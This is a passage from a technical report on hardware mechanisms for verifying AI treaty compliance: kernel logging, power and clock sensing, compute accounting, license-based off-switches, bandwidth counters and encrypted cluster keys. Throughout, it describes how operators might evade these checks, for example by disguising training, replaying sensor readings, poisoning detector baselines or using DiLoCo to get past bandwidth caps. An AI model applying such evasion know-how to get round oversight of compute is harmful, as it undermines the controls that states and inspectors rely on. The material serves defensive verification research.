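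Counting clock cycles gives a tighter limit, because accelerators slow their clocks when they get hot or reach a power limit. The module wouldn't need to read the count often, since a 64-bit cycle counter at 2 GHz takes about 290 years to overflow. But the clock can keep running while the accelerator is idle, so the count can still overstate the work.

Performance counters are registers inside the accelerator that count events. Petrie and Aarne's examples are operations, memory accesses and use of the links between chips. Reading a hundred 8-byte counters every second would produce 800 bytes per second, less than 2% of what the bus can carry. A running total of individual operations needs more than 8 bytes, because at 10¹⁵ operations a second an 8-byte total would overflow after about five hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes, enough for almost 8 × 10²⁸ operations.

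A total count of operations doesn't show what they were for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who reports using 80% of a data center to serve users and 20% for training, when the whole data center is training one model. They suggest that software could combine counters, power readings and communication patterns to classify the work, though it would sometimes flag permitted work and sometimes miss forbidden work. A developer with access to the classifier could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. As one partial remedy, they propose keeping the old records and running improved classifiers on them later, so that a developer who fooled one version would still risk discovery.

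### Kernel logs

A log of every kernel an accelerator runs would reveal more about its work than totals would. Measured rates on real workloads are far above the 10 kernels a second that Petrie and Aarne estimate.

*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing system that Tencent runs on a training cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU runs 10,000 to 100,000 kernels a minute. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports 206,503 kernels in 39.84 seconds of computing time while Huawei's Ascend chips trained a DeepSeek-V4 model. The highest rates come from *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), which timed small models on one H100. Llama-3.2-1B ran 850 kernels in 22 ms while processing a 512-token prompt. OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its parts, ran 13,741 in 260.5 ms.

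| Source of the rate | Kernels per second, per accelerator | Log at 1 KB per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 10 | 10 KB/s |
| Zhou and colleagues, large training cluster | 170–1,700 | 0.17–1.7 MB/s |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, training on Ascend chips | 5,200 (computing time only) | 5.2 MB/s |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 39,000 | 39 MB/s |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, OLMoE | 53,000 | 53 MB/s |

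The rates per second are calculated from the measured counts and times. At 10,000 kernels a second, a round figure within this range, the log grows by 10 MB/s, or 80 Mb/s. That is 200 times what the bus can carry, but a light load for the chip itself. A single 2.5 Gb/s lane at 180 nm could carry about 25 times the log's data rate, and a 180 nm hash core would be busy less than 2% of the time.

The module can't store such a log, which would fill its 80 KiB of memory in 8 ms and reach 864 GB in a day. Instead, it can keep a 32-byte running digest. For each new entry, it hashes the previous digest together with the entry and stores only the result. The host keeps the full log on ordinary disks. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the log will no longer match the digest.

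If the module has only the slow bus, the log has to be compressed before it is sent. This is easier because the same kernels run many times. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 93,053 kernel launches but only 222 different kernel names while OLMoE generated ten tokens for each of four prompts. The module could receive each kernel's description once and then a short reference for every launch. With 4-byte references, 10,000 launches a second would produce 40 KB/s, which barely fits on the bus. Real entries would probably need to be longer, since the same kernel can run on inputs of different sizes.

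Summaries can be far smaller. ARGUS collects about 10 MB of raw kernel data per GPU in each training step and reduces it to a 420 KB trace and a 2.7 KB statistical summary. At about 15 steps a minute, the raw data comes to 2.5 MB/s, the trace to 105 KB/s and the summary to 0.7 KB/s, so only the summary would fit on the bus. The summary records how often each group of kernels ran and how long they typically took. Engineers can use this to find a faulty GPU, but a forbidden training run might have much the same statistics as a permitted one.

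The slowdown from collecting the data looks acceptable. Zhou and colleagues found that ARGUS slowed training by less than 2%, while the profiler built into PyTorch, the most common software for training models, slowed it by 20% to 44%. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% increase in cost would be tolerable in typical cases.

The number of launches also depends on the software. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. An H100 using this feature to run a 7-billion-parameter model took 11.78 ms to generate each token, so the host would send only about 85 commands a second. A module that already had a digest of the recorded sequence could easily log those commands. Developers also have a performance reason to use CUDA Graphs, which made generation about 26% faster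 in Chen's test. However, the feature usually needs operations whose sizes and order stay fixed, so it is poorly suited to models like OLMoE.

All these logs describe the instructions the accelerator received. Petrie and Aarne note that such a log is useful only if the accelerator can be trusted to carry out those instructions.

### Logs for a whole cluster

A training run uses many accelerators, and checking the whole run may require records from all of them. Petrie and Aarne calculate that 100,000 accelerators, each running only 10 kernels a second, would add 1 GB/s to a shared log. A million would add 10 GB/s, which they say is faster than a solid-state drive can write. At 10,000 kernels a second, the rates would be 1 TB/s and 10 TB/s. Receiving 1 TB/s would take more than twice the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chip. Compression reduces the volume, but not enough to solve the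 problem. *Flare* (2025) reports that a standard profiler produced 5.5 GB of logs for each training step of a Llama model on 512 GPUs, or 451 MB after compression.

Each module would therefore have to process its own accelerator's log and share only a result. Digests from 100,000 modules add up to 3.2 MB. A computer in the data center could arrange them in a hash tree with 17 levels, and an inspector could match any one accelerator's log to the root with 544 bytes of sibling digests. Totals are just as compact, but adding them correctly requires knowing which accelerators worked on the same model. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send a tally with the data between accelerators, but a module beside the data path can't attach the tally by itself.

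### Management modules as a precedent

Data centers already put small security devices beside the data path. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), an Open Compute Project standard, moves a server's management and security functions from the motherboard to a separate card (Antmicro, 2025). The card communicates with the main board partly through a link that bundles many low-speed signals (Antmicro, 2026).

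Existing cards contain much of what a verification module would need. One sold by Flex has a chip that protects the server's firmware, circuits for common signature schemes, and filters that monitor I²C traffic. With a different security chip, the card also supports LMS and XMSS, signature schemes based on hash functions instead of lattices. A Cloudflare and Lenovo design from the Open Compute Project (2023) includes I²C and PCIe connections. Antmicro has published a complete open-source card design, which would make the board easier to inspect, though inspectors would still have to examine the chips on it.

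Petrie and Aarne consider the DC-SCM a relatively simple place for a guarantee processor, because operators can replace the card without replacing the motherboard, and the card's speed has little effect on the accelerators. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. The precedent is weaker on security, because a data center's owner normally installs these cards to protect its own servers from outsiders, while under a treaty the owner is the one who might tamper with them.

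The PCIe connection could make such a module much more useful. PCIe devices run at the fastest speed both ends support, so a 180 nm module with one 2.5 Gb/s lane could in principle work in a modern slot and receive about 250 MB/s. It could then read a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of memory in 19 minutes instead of 67 days, or a 1 MB piece in 4 ms. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a card in this position might be able to read HBM directly, which would let the module fetch random pieces itself instead of asking the host for them. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake the data as it passes through other components, and that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, as of 2025, blocked such reads. The faster connection would also make theft easier, since a compromised module could read 1 TB of weights in 67 minutes, though it would still need a way to get them out of the building.

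## Reading power and clocks with slow sensors

Nearly everything a module beside the data path can sign, such as weight digests and kernel logs, comes from the accelerator or its host. Electric current is an exception because the module can measure it on the supply wires with its own sensor, so an operator can change the reading only by changing what the accelerator does or tampering with the sensor.

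Power is voltage multiplied by current. To measure the current, engineers can put a small resistor of known value in the supply wire. If 50 A flows through a half-milliohm resistor, the voltage across it is 25 mV. A converter turns this voltage and the supply voltage into numbers, and the module multiplies the current by the supply voltage. For example, 50 A at 12 V is 600 W. Adding up the readings over time gives the energy in joules.

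A Rogowski coil is easier to install because it clamps around the wire and picks up the changing magnetic field. It misses steady current, so it can show patterns of activity but can't measure total power by itself. The sensors also have to cover every supply. Quarch's *Power as the Key Metric in AI Compute* describes a commercial analyzer that taps the 3.3 V and 12 V lines in an accelerator card's slot as well as the card's separate 12 V cable.

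### Sampling rates

Samples can only show changes slower than half the sampling rate.

| Samples per second | Data per channel at 16 bits | Fastest change shown | What the readings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 b/s | 0.5 Hz | Average power, and whether the accelerator is busy |
| 1,000 | 16 kb/s | 500 Hz | Training steps and the phases within them |
| 250,000 | 4 Mb/s | 125 kHz | Nearly all the variation that reaches the supply wires |

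The evidence for the last two rows comes mainly from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), which recorded the current of an NVIDIA H200 about ten million times a second. Almost all the variation was below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz. The paper's software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 96.6% accuracy at the full sampling rate, and with 94.6% accuracy on the same recordings reduced to 38,000 samples a second.

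The 4 Mb/s in the bottom row is ten times what the 400 kb/s management bus can carry, but less than 0.2% of the capacity of a single 2.5 Gb/s lane. Measuring voltage as well as current doubles the load to 8 Mb/s. Even 180 nm converters can sample hundreds of times faster than this requires. A 180 nm chip running at 85 MHz has 340 clock cycles per sample, which is enough to multiply and average. It can't keep the raw samples, because one channel produces 43 GB a day, but it could send averages over the bus.

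### Built-in readings and external meters

Accelerators already measure their own power, and software such as NVIDIA's NVML or AMD's amd-smi reports it. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory at Heidelberg University, compared such readings with those from an external board that measures the supply lines more than 400 times a second, with an error of about 3% or less. While an AMD RX 7900 GRE trained a small image-recognition model, amd-smi reported about 20 W less than the board, and the two energy totals differed by 11.7%. The totals differed by 15.9% for a model that used memory more heavily. Part of the gap arises because AMD's figure covers the chip, while the external board also captures losses in the card's voltage regulators.

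The accuracy of built-in readings varies from card to card. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source external sensor, found that the built-in readings of another AMD card, the W7700, closely matched the sensor's. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, the built-in energy readings agreed reasonably well but were too coarse in time to follow individual kernels. *TOOLING MORE TOOLS* (Huo, 2026) reports that the error in a common built-in energy counter for processors changes with the chip's generation, its architecture and even the instructions it runs, so a single correction factor would not fix the readings.

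The accuracy of NVIDIA's power readings is often given as ±5%, which *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites from the company's documentation. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that this figure is for two much older generations of GPU, and that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy for the A100's energy counter. NVML's power figure is also an average over one second, which hides short phases of work, so *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used the energy counter instead. On A100s and H100s, the power readings sample only about a quarter of the running time, so they could miss heavy work in the gaps.

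External meters can be much more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* used a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s. The meter's rated error at the settings used works out to about 2.3 W on a 1,000 W reading. But according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), such meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to extend to large clusters. If a treaty already required a module on every accelerator, the module could include the sensor.

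For inspectors, independence matters even more than accuracy, because built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones.

### Counting clock edges

A power reading is easier to interpret alongside the accelerator's clock rate. Faster clocks generally need a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that normal voltage adjustments can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

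A slow module can measure a fast clock if the accelerator divides it first. A divider that outputs one pulse every 64 cycles turns a 2 GHz clock into a 31.25 MHz signal, which a 180 nm circuit can count. The module counts the rising edges for one second and multiplies by 64. Because the count can be off by one edge, the resolution is about 64 Hz. The module's own timer would limit the accuracy more, because a crystal that is off by 20 parts per million shifts the result by 40 kHz, though that is only a small fraction of 2 GHz. The count fits in four bytes. Counting for one millisecond instead would track changes faster but reduce the resolution to about 64 kHz.

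The accelerator would have to expose at least the clock of its arithmetic circuits, and the HBM clock if inspectors want to estimate memory activity. If different parts of the chip can run at different speeds, each part needs its own clock output. NVIDIA's software already reports both clocks, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read them once a second in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A physical output for the module would need the chipmaker's cooperation, and inspectors would have to check that it carried the real clock signal.

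Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to establish the clock rate: signed readings from the card, a rule that locks the clock, or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions. They consider none ready for use. The antenna is attractive because it wouldn't depend on the accelerator's own report.

### Comparing physical readings with declared work

Compute accounting means estimating how much work a data center did and checking that estimate against the work it declared. Baker and colleagues describe three versions, which inspectors could partly combine.

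The simplest check counts chip-hours and assumes the declared work ran efficiently. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours. If the meters show 8 million, 1.1 million remain unexplained. Inspectors would assume a high efficiency, because a developer who beat the assumed figure could use the time saved for hidden work. But at 50%, the same run accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours, so an honest developer with slow software could fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest using an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice and giving them technical help to reach it.

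A more direct version estimates operations from energy:

operations = energy in joules × operations per joule

This counts every operation the hardware performs. Training software often computes intermediate results twice to save memory, so the count can exceed the number of operations the model needs. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much repetition a developer may claim. Their remaining version checks whether each chip-hour has the pattern of power or data traffic expected from the declared work.

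One meter at the data center's entrance is easy to install, but its readings include cooling, CPUs and network equipment. Separate sensors for each accelerator give a better estimate of accelerator power but require thousands of devices. Inspectors would still need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing meters at different levels could help. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% as common accuracy classes for utility meters. In a 100 MW data center, a 0.5% error is 500 kW, enough to run about 390 H100s at their servers' rated power. But two meters can agree more closely than their ratings suggest. Parshall found that two 0.5% meters on either side of a campus transformer agreed to about 0.02% of a load of roughly 1 MW.

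### How much work the margin could hide

Kimpson and colleagues measured the quantities needed to work out what a power meter might miss on an A100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2020. An operator might declare 16-bit arithmetic at 42% of the chip's peak, or 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The card's other power use ranged from 60 to 101 W, including a ±5% allowance for sensor error.

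| | Lowest honest power | Highest honest power |
|---|---|---|
| Declared arithmetic | 144 W | 287 W |
| Everything else on the card | 60 W | 101 W |
| Total | 204 W | 388 W |

An inspector with only a power meter has to accept any reading up to 388 W. A cheat who keeps the honest part at 204 W therefore has 184 W to spare. The cheapest operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, use at least 0.51 picojoules each:

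184 W ÷ 0.51 picojoules = 361 trillion hidden operations per second

That is 1.16 times the A100's 16-bit peak. It is possible in theory because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast and is free 58% of the time. A better meter would help little, because the allowance for sensor error contributes 8 W of the 184 W, while uncertainty about the energy per operation contributes 143 W.

The 1.16 figure is a worst case, since it assumes that a cheat can reach all the favorable extremes at once, including multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. But on a second A100, Kimpson and colleagues ran cheating workloads that used the same energy as honest ones while doing hidden work equal to as much as 41% of the card's 16-bit capacity. They measured energy with the chip's own counter, so their results don't include the errors an external meter would add.

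More information shrinks the margin considerably. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 116% |
| The clock rate is known, and re-running the declared work shows its energy use | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost as much energy as those in two tested transformer blocks | 7.1% |
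| The card stays loaded with work, so its other power use has a higher minimum | 5.9% |

Without the clock, re-running the work would leave the limit in the second row at about 100%. That row also assumes that energy per operation differs by no more than 0.05 picojoules between the inspector's hardware and the operator's. The biggest remaining improvement, from 34% to 7.1%, comes from an assumption about what the cheat would run, which the inspector can't check with a meter.

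Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these limits to whole clusters. If the same shares applied to 10,000 A100s, 5.9% would allow about 6 × 10²⁴ hidden operations a year, and 116% would allow about 10²⁶.

### Recognizing training by its pattern

Inspectors can also look for hidden work in the shape of the power trace. A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. During the update, the chip mostly waits on memory, so power dips briefly. Inference has no backward pass or update.

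Rahman and Tajdari tested how well NVIDIA's built-in readings reveal training. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature, clocks and memory use, once a second on nine types of GPU. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads when it had no examples of that disguise. An operator who controls the hardware could also falsify the readings, so the method needs a way to protect them.

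Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping a coil around an H200's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and reached 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69% on the models for which they report the slowdown. The classifier caught training at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises, without having seen examples of them. In the fourth, the operator changed only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference. Detection fell to 48–88%, but adding a rule that detected a dip in power raised it to at least 98%.

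The inspector may not need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a detector only recordings of permitted inference and idling, and had it flag anything else. The detector sampled an H200's current about 200,000 times a second. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, so a busy data center with many models could be much harder to monitor.

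The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the operator's own chips produce them. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have warned the inspectors. Kimpson recommends that they witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. The detector still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so the tests need to include well-disguised examples to expose this failure.

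Both H200 experiments used a laboratory oscilloscope, not a mature-node module. Petrie and Aarne mention a power-measurement prototype as an example of a flexHEG component that measures an accelerator from outside. A mature-node module could handle the data rates in the experiments, but it might run short of memory. Five seconds of current measurements at Kimpson's sampling rate take up 2 MB, which is nearly all the on-chip memory estimated earlier for a 28 nm module and about 24 times the amount estimated for a 180 nm module. The 180 nm module would have to analyze the signal in short pieces or use external memory.

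A much slower sensor might be enough to detect a large training run. Many accelerators compute together and then exchange gradients, so the facility's power draw can rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter for a whole data center and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A one-second average can cover a complete cycle and erase the signal. At 16 bits per reading, two readings a second produce only 32 bits of data a second.

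In the same simulations, varying the amount of work in each training step disguised training best. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training tests, this disguise required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. An operator with large enough batteries could smooth out the power draw completely, a case the simulations did not include.

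### Quantity and content

Power readings are better at showing how much work an accelerator did than what the work was for, so they may not meet a treaty's requirements. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifying only totals, such as a model's training operations or the share of computing used for training, will probably not be sufficient.

The experiments support part of this objection. Kimpson's detector reacted the same way to a training run whether the run kept its weight updates or discarded them all. It also scored undeclared non-AI work about the same as hidden training. An alarm therefore means that the accelerator is doing something other than its declared work, and inspectors have to find out what. If a developer trained the declared model on forbidden data, the power trace would probably look almost normal.

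Power does reveal some of what a chip is computing. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings from GPUs to identify a transformer model's family with more than 89% average accuracy, and details such as its attention heads with 100% accuracy. Inspectors could use this method to check that the declared type of model is running, but raw power traces can also expose trade secrets, so the inspected state would want the module to analyze the traces itself and send out only the result. Two models with the same structure but different weights would still be hard to tell apart by power, so confirming which one is running requires a digest of the weights or a re-run of the work.

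## Limiting an accelerator without carrying its traffic

Meters and logs can show that an operator broke a limit, but only afterwards. A treaty might also call for hardware that stops the work. A slow module can send the command to halt, because the command takes only a few bytes however fast the accelerator runs. The harder part is ensuring that a fast circuit acts on the command and that the operator can't easily bypass it.

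### Allowances that run out

Under offline licensing, a regulator grants an accelerator an allowance, and the accelerator works only while some of that allowance remains. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each license is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of one accelerator and a license number. The accelerator processes each license in four steps.

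1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the license carries its own ID.
2. It confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number permanently and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs, and halts at zero unless it finds another valid license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 5.8 days at 2 GHz.

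The record of used licenses needs memory that the operator can't rewrite, or the operator could reuse one license indefinitely. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. An accelerator may have only tens or hundreds to spare, and with 100 fuses and a five-year life, each license would have to last about 18 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a counter that saves its value to flash memory every hour or so, with a capacitor to power one last save if the supply fails. A mature-node module would suit this, because factories commonly build flash into chips at 40 nm and above but rarely below 28 nm.

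Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time in use. Unused cycles never expire, though, so an operator who had saved 60 of the example licenses could keep working for almost a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence that the old licenses are used up before granting more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which would let a license expire on a fixed date. But the clock needs power even when the accelerator is off, and an attacker might slow it by changing its temperature or disturbing its power supply. A license could set both an expiry date and a number of cycles, so the cycle limit would still apply if someone tampered with the clock.

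*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that avoids stockpiling in another way. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the accelerator, each controlling an essential function such as data routing. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a license signed for that number. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so old licenses are useless. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

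The blocks have to be on the accelerator, but a slow module could deliver their licenses. The random numbers and elliptic-curve signatures for 10,000 blocks total 800 KB, which would take 16 seconds to send over a 50 kB/s management bus. With ML-DSA-65 signatures, delivery would take about 11 minutes, which is still acceptable for licenses that last half a day or more. It would be safer for the module to pass licenses on without signing them, because signing would require it to hold a secret key that could be stolen. The blocks store only a public key, which is useless to a thief.

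Licensing is a slow way to stop an accelerator, because the regulator has to wait for the current allowance to run out. Hourly licenses would shorten the wait, but then a network failure of little more than an hour could stop a whole data center. In the 2025 design, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup.

Almost any failure of the module or the network eventually halts the accelerator. This helps enforcement, but it gives great power to whoever holds the signing keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as the main advantage, because a national regulator or treaty body could halt chips already in use by declining to renew their licenses. A state could also use this power to idle a rival's data centers during a dispute. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses, and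 destroying every copy would permanently disable the accelerators.

Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign. With only two rival states, either can shut down the other if both must sign, and each can license itself if one signature is enough. Adding a third party and requiring any two signatures would solve both problems, unless two of the three worked together.

### A slow supervisor for a fast counter

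A license turns the whole accelerator on or off. O'Gara and colleagues note that a limit could instead apply to one capability, such as memory transfers. A slow module can't count data moving at terabytes per second, but it can set a budget for a simple, fast counter to enforce.

Engineers have designed such counters for chips in cars, where an AI accelerator might otherwise use bandwidth needed by the processor that handles braking. *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source example. A controller sets a byte budget and the length of the period it covers. The counter subtracts every transfer from the budget, disconnects the sender when nothing is left, and restores the full budget when the next period begins.

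Suppose a treaty limits a 100 GB/s link to an average of 1 GB/s. The module could set a budget of 1 MB per millisecond. At full speed, the accelerator would use up this budget in 10 microseconds and then wait for the remaining 990. Sending a new budget takes less than a millisecond even over the management bus, and the counter enforces it with clock-cycle precision.

The circuit is small and adds little delay. The extended version of *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the budget units add one clock cycle of delay and make up 1.4% of a simulated 12 nm chip. The tracking counters need about 2,000 gates for each region of memory they monitor. At 1.5 GHz, a 64-bit connection like the one in that chip carries 96 Gb/s, far less than an accelerator's fastest links. A counter for those links would have to process more transfers at once, but it would need only their sizes,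 not their contents.

However, the counter has to be on the fast side of the connection, where the other state has the least reason to trust the hardware. If the counter secretly recorded only 1% of the bytes, the accelerator could send 100 times its limit without the module detecting it. The counter's few thousand gates are much easier to inspect than a whole accelerator, but if they are on a 3 nm chip, few states could make the chip or examine it closely.

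A treaty version of AXI-REALM should also start with a budget of zero after a reset. The existing design lets all traffic through until a trusted processor configures it, so an operator could escape the limit by restarting the machine. Benz and colleagues propose letting a security chip claim the settings during startup or giving it an exclusive connection to them. The exclusive connection would be safer here, because the operator controls the other processors that might claim the settings first.

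If the module failed, the counter would keep restoring the last budget it received. An operator with a generous budget could therefore benefit from breaking the module before the limit tightened. Giving each budget an expiry date would prevent this, but a module failure would then stop the link. The party that sets the budgets could also misuse them to slow a rival's work by a few percent, which would be harder to notice than a shutdown.

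The module could also limit power, clock rate or link width. Accelerators already have settings for power and clock rate, but their own firmware usually enforces them. A switch on the power supply would work independently of the accelerator. A 180 nm chip could operate the switch within milliseconds, and the switch could be built to cut the power whenever the module stops sending a signal. Cutting the power erases the accelerator's memory, so the operator could lose all the work since the last saved copy because of a false alarm or a hostile command.

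Partial limits are weaker. An accelerator uses less energy per operation at lower voltages, so at half power it usually does well over half its normal work. Narrowing a PCIe link from 16 lanes to one cuts its capacity from 128 GB/s to 8 GB/s, counting both directions. The connected devices can usually renegotiate the width within milliseconds, but inspectors may prefer to remove the lanes physically so software can't restore them. All of these limits also slow permitted work, and an operator can make up for a slower accelerator by running it longer.

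### Approving keys instead of packets

A module can control which accelerators work together by managing the keys for fast cipher engines that encrypt everything the accelerators exchange. An accelerator without the right key can't use what it receives. The module can be slow because each key is only 32 bytes and the engines handle the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 already has such engines for PCIe, though its NVLink ports would probably need their own.

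Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for forming an encrypted cluster, in which each guarantee processor acts as the module for its own node.

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each module makes a list of the devices to which its own node will send.
3. It asks a central authority to approve the list and supply the devices' public keys, or finds the keys in a local table.
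4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the cipher engine for outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved device and sends it.
6. The receiving modules decrypt the key, check the approval if the treaty requires one, and load the key into their engines for incoming data.

The slow steps use public-key cryptography. Assuming each operation takes 5 ms, encrypting a session key for each of 100 peers takes 0.5 seconds, and for each of 100,000 peers it takes 500 seconds. In a cluster where every accelerator sends to every other, each module also has to decrypt a key from every peer, which roughly doubles the time, to about 17 minutes for 100,000 peers. That setup time is tolerable for a training run that lasts weeks.

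The management bus could be a tighter limit. A session key encrypted with ML-KEM-768, a quantum-resistant standard, takes 1,088 bytes, so sending 100,000 of them at 50 kB/s would take 36 minutes. Large clusters would need a faster control link or fewer direct connections. Petrie and Aarne note that central approval would also reduce public-key work.

Each source uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI programs often send the same data to many accelerators. One compromised node therefore exposes the traffic of every source whose key it holds, which is all of the traffic in a cluster of 1,000 nodes where every node sends to every other. An attacker could also forge messages from those sources. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each source occasionally sign a digest of what it has sent, which would reveal forgeries but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

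Removing an accelerator from a running cluster means replacing every session key it holds. Each source has to encrypt a new key for each of its remaining peers, so the reaction time is again about 0.5 seconds for 100 peers and 500 seconds for 100,000. If a module fails, its accelerator can keep using its current keys but can't join a new cluster. The cipher engine therefore has to enforce an expiry time on the keys. Otherwise, an operator could disable the modules and keep a forbidden cluster running.

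The central authority never receives the session keys, so it can't read the traffic. But it learns the size and layout of every cluster, and it could delay a rival's projects by withholding approval. Local key tables avoid both problems but give up central control over who connects to whom. Either way, the states have to trust the cipher engines to use the approved keys and to leave no unencrypted route open, which is one reason to put encryption inside the trusted device.

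O'Gara and colleagues describe a related scheme, the adjustable cap, in which accelerators check one another's identities and refuse to communicate with more than a set number of others. They also point out that a few compromised devices could get around the cap by acting as a bridge between two clusters, since the clusters can train copies of the same model and exchange only their averaged gradients.

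### Groups with narrow exits

Fixed Set, a proposal that O'Gara and colleagues trace to Kulp and colleagues (2024), would also cap the amount of data that leaves a group of accelerators. The accelerators in a group have fast links to one another but very little bandwidth to anything outside. If the cap is low enough, a slow module can carry all the outside traffic, and nobody has to trust a counter or cipher engine on the accelerator. A 180 nm module can carry 10 Gb/s over four 2.5 Gb/s lanes.

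*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out a version that inspectors could add to existing data centers with special network equipment. It relies on the fact that serving a model to users takes much less communication than training it across several groups of accelerators. The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 H100s.

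In ordinary data-parallel training, each group has its own copy of the model and shares its gradients after every step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to about 810 GB, and a step took 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive about 131 GB/s. To serve users, the same group needs to send and receive only text, in units called tokens. Scher and Thiergart estimate 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or 85 KB/s. That is about 1.5 million times less than training requires.

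The proposed cap is 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, only two and a half times the speed of the management bus. The table shows how long one group would take to send the gradients of a larger, trillion-parameter model at this cap and at 10 Gb/s.

| Gradients sent | Size | Time at 10 Gb/s | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 1,600 seconds | 185 days |
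| Compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 44 hours |

If a step took six seconds, sending 2 TB at 10 Gb/s after every step would make training more than 250 times slower. But developers can compress the gradients and exchange them less often. In DiLoCo, each group of accelerators trains alone for many steps before combining its changes with the other groups' changes. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 test in which a model with 150 million parameters, trained with 500 steps between exchanges, performed about as well as with ordinary training. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters, results were slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges and worse still with 500. Another method, CocktailSGD, compressed gradients 117-fold without hurting performance, though only in fine-tuning.

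Combining 100-fold compression with 100 steps between exchanges would defeat the 10 Gb/s cap. The group would need 16 seconds of transfer for every 10 minutes of training, and could keep computing during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, is a further improvement. Groups exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training during the transfer and send the values at low precision. The researchers reported that this needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, with similar quality, on models with billions of parameters.

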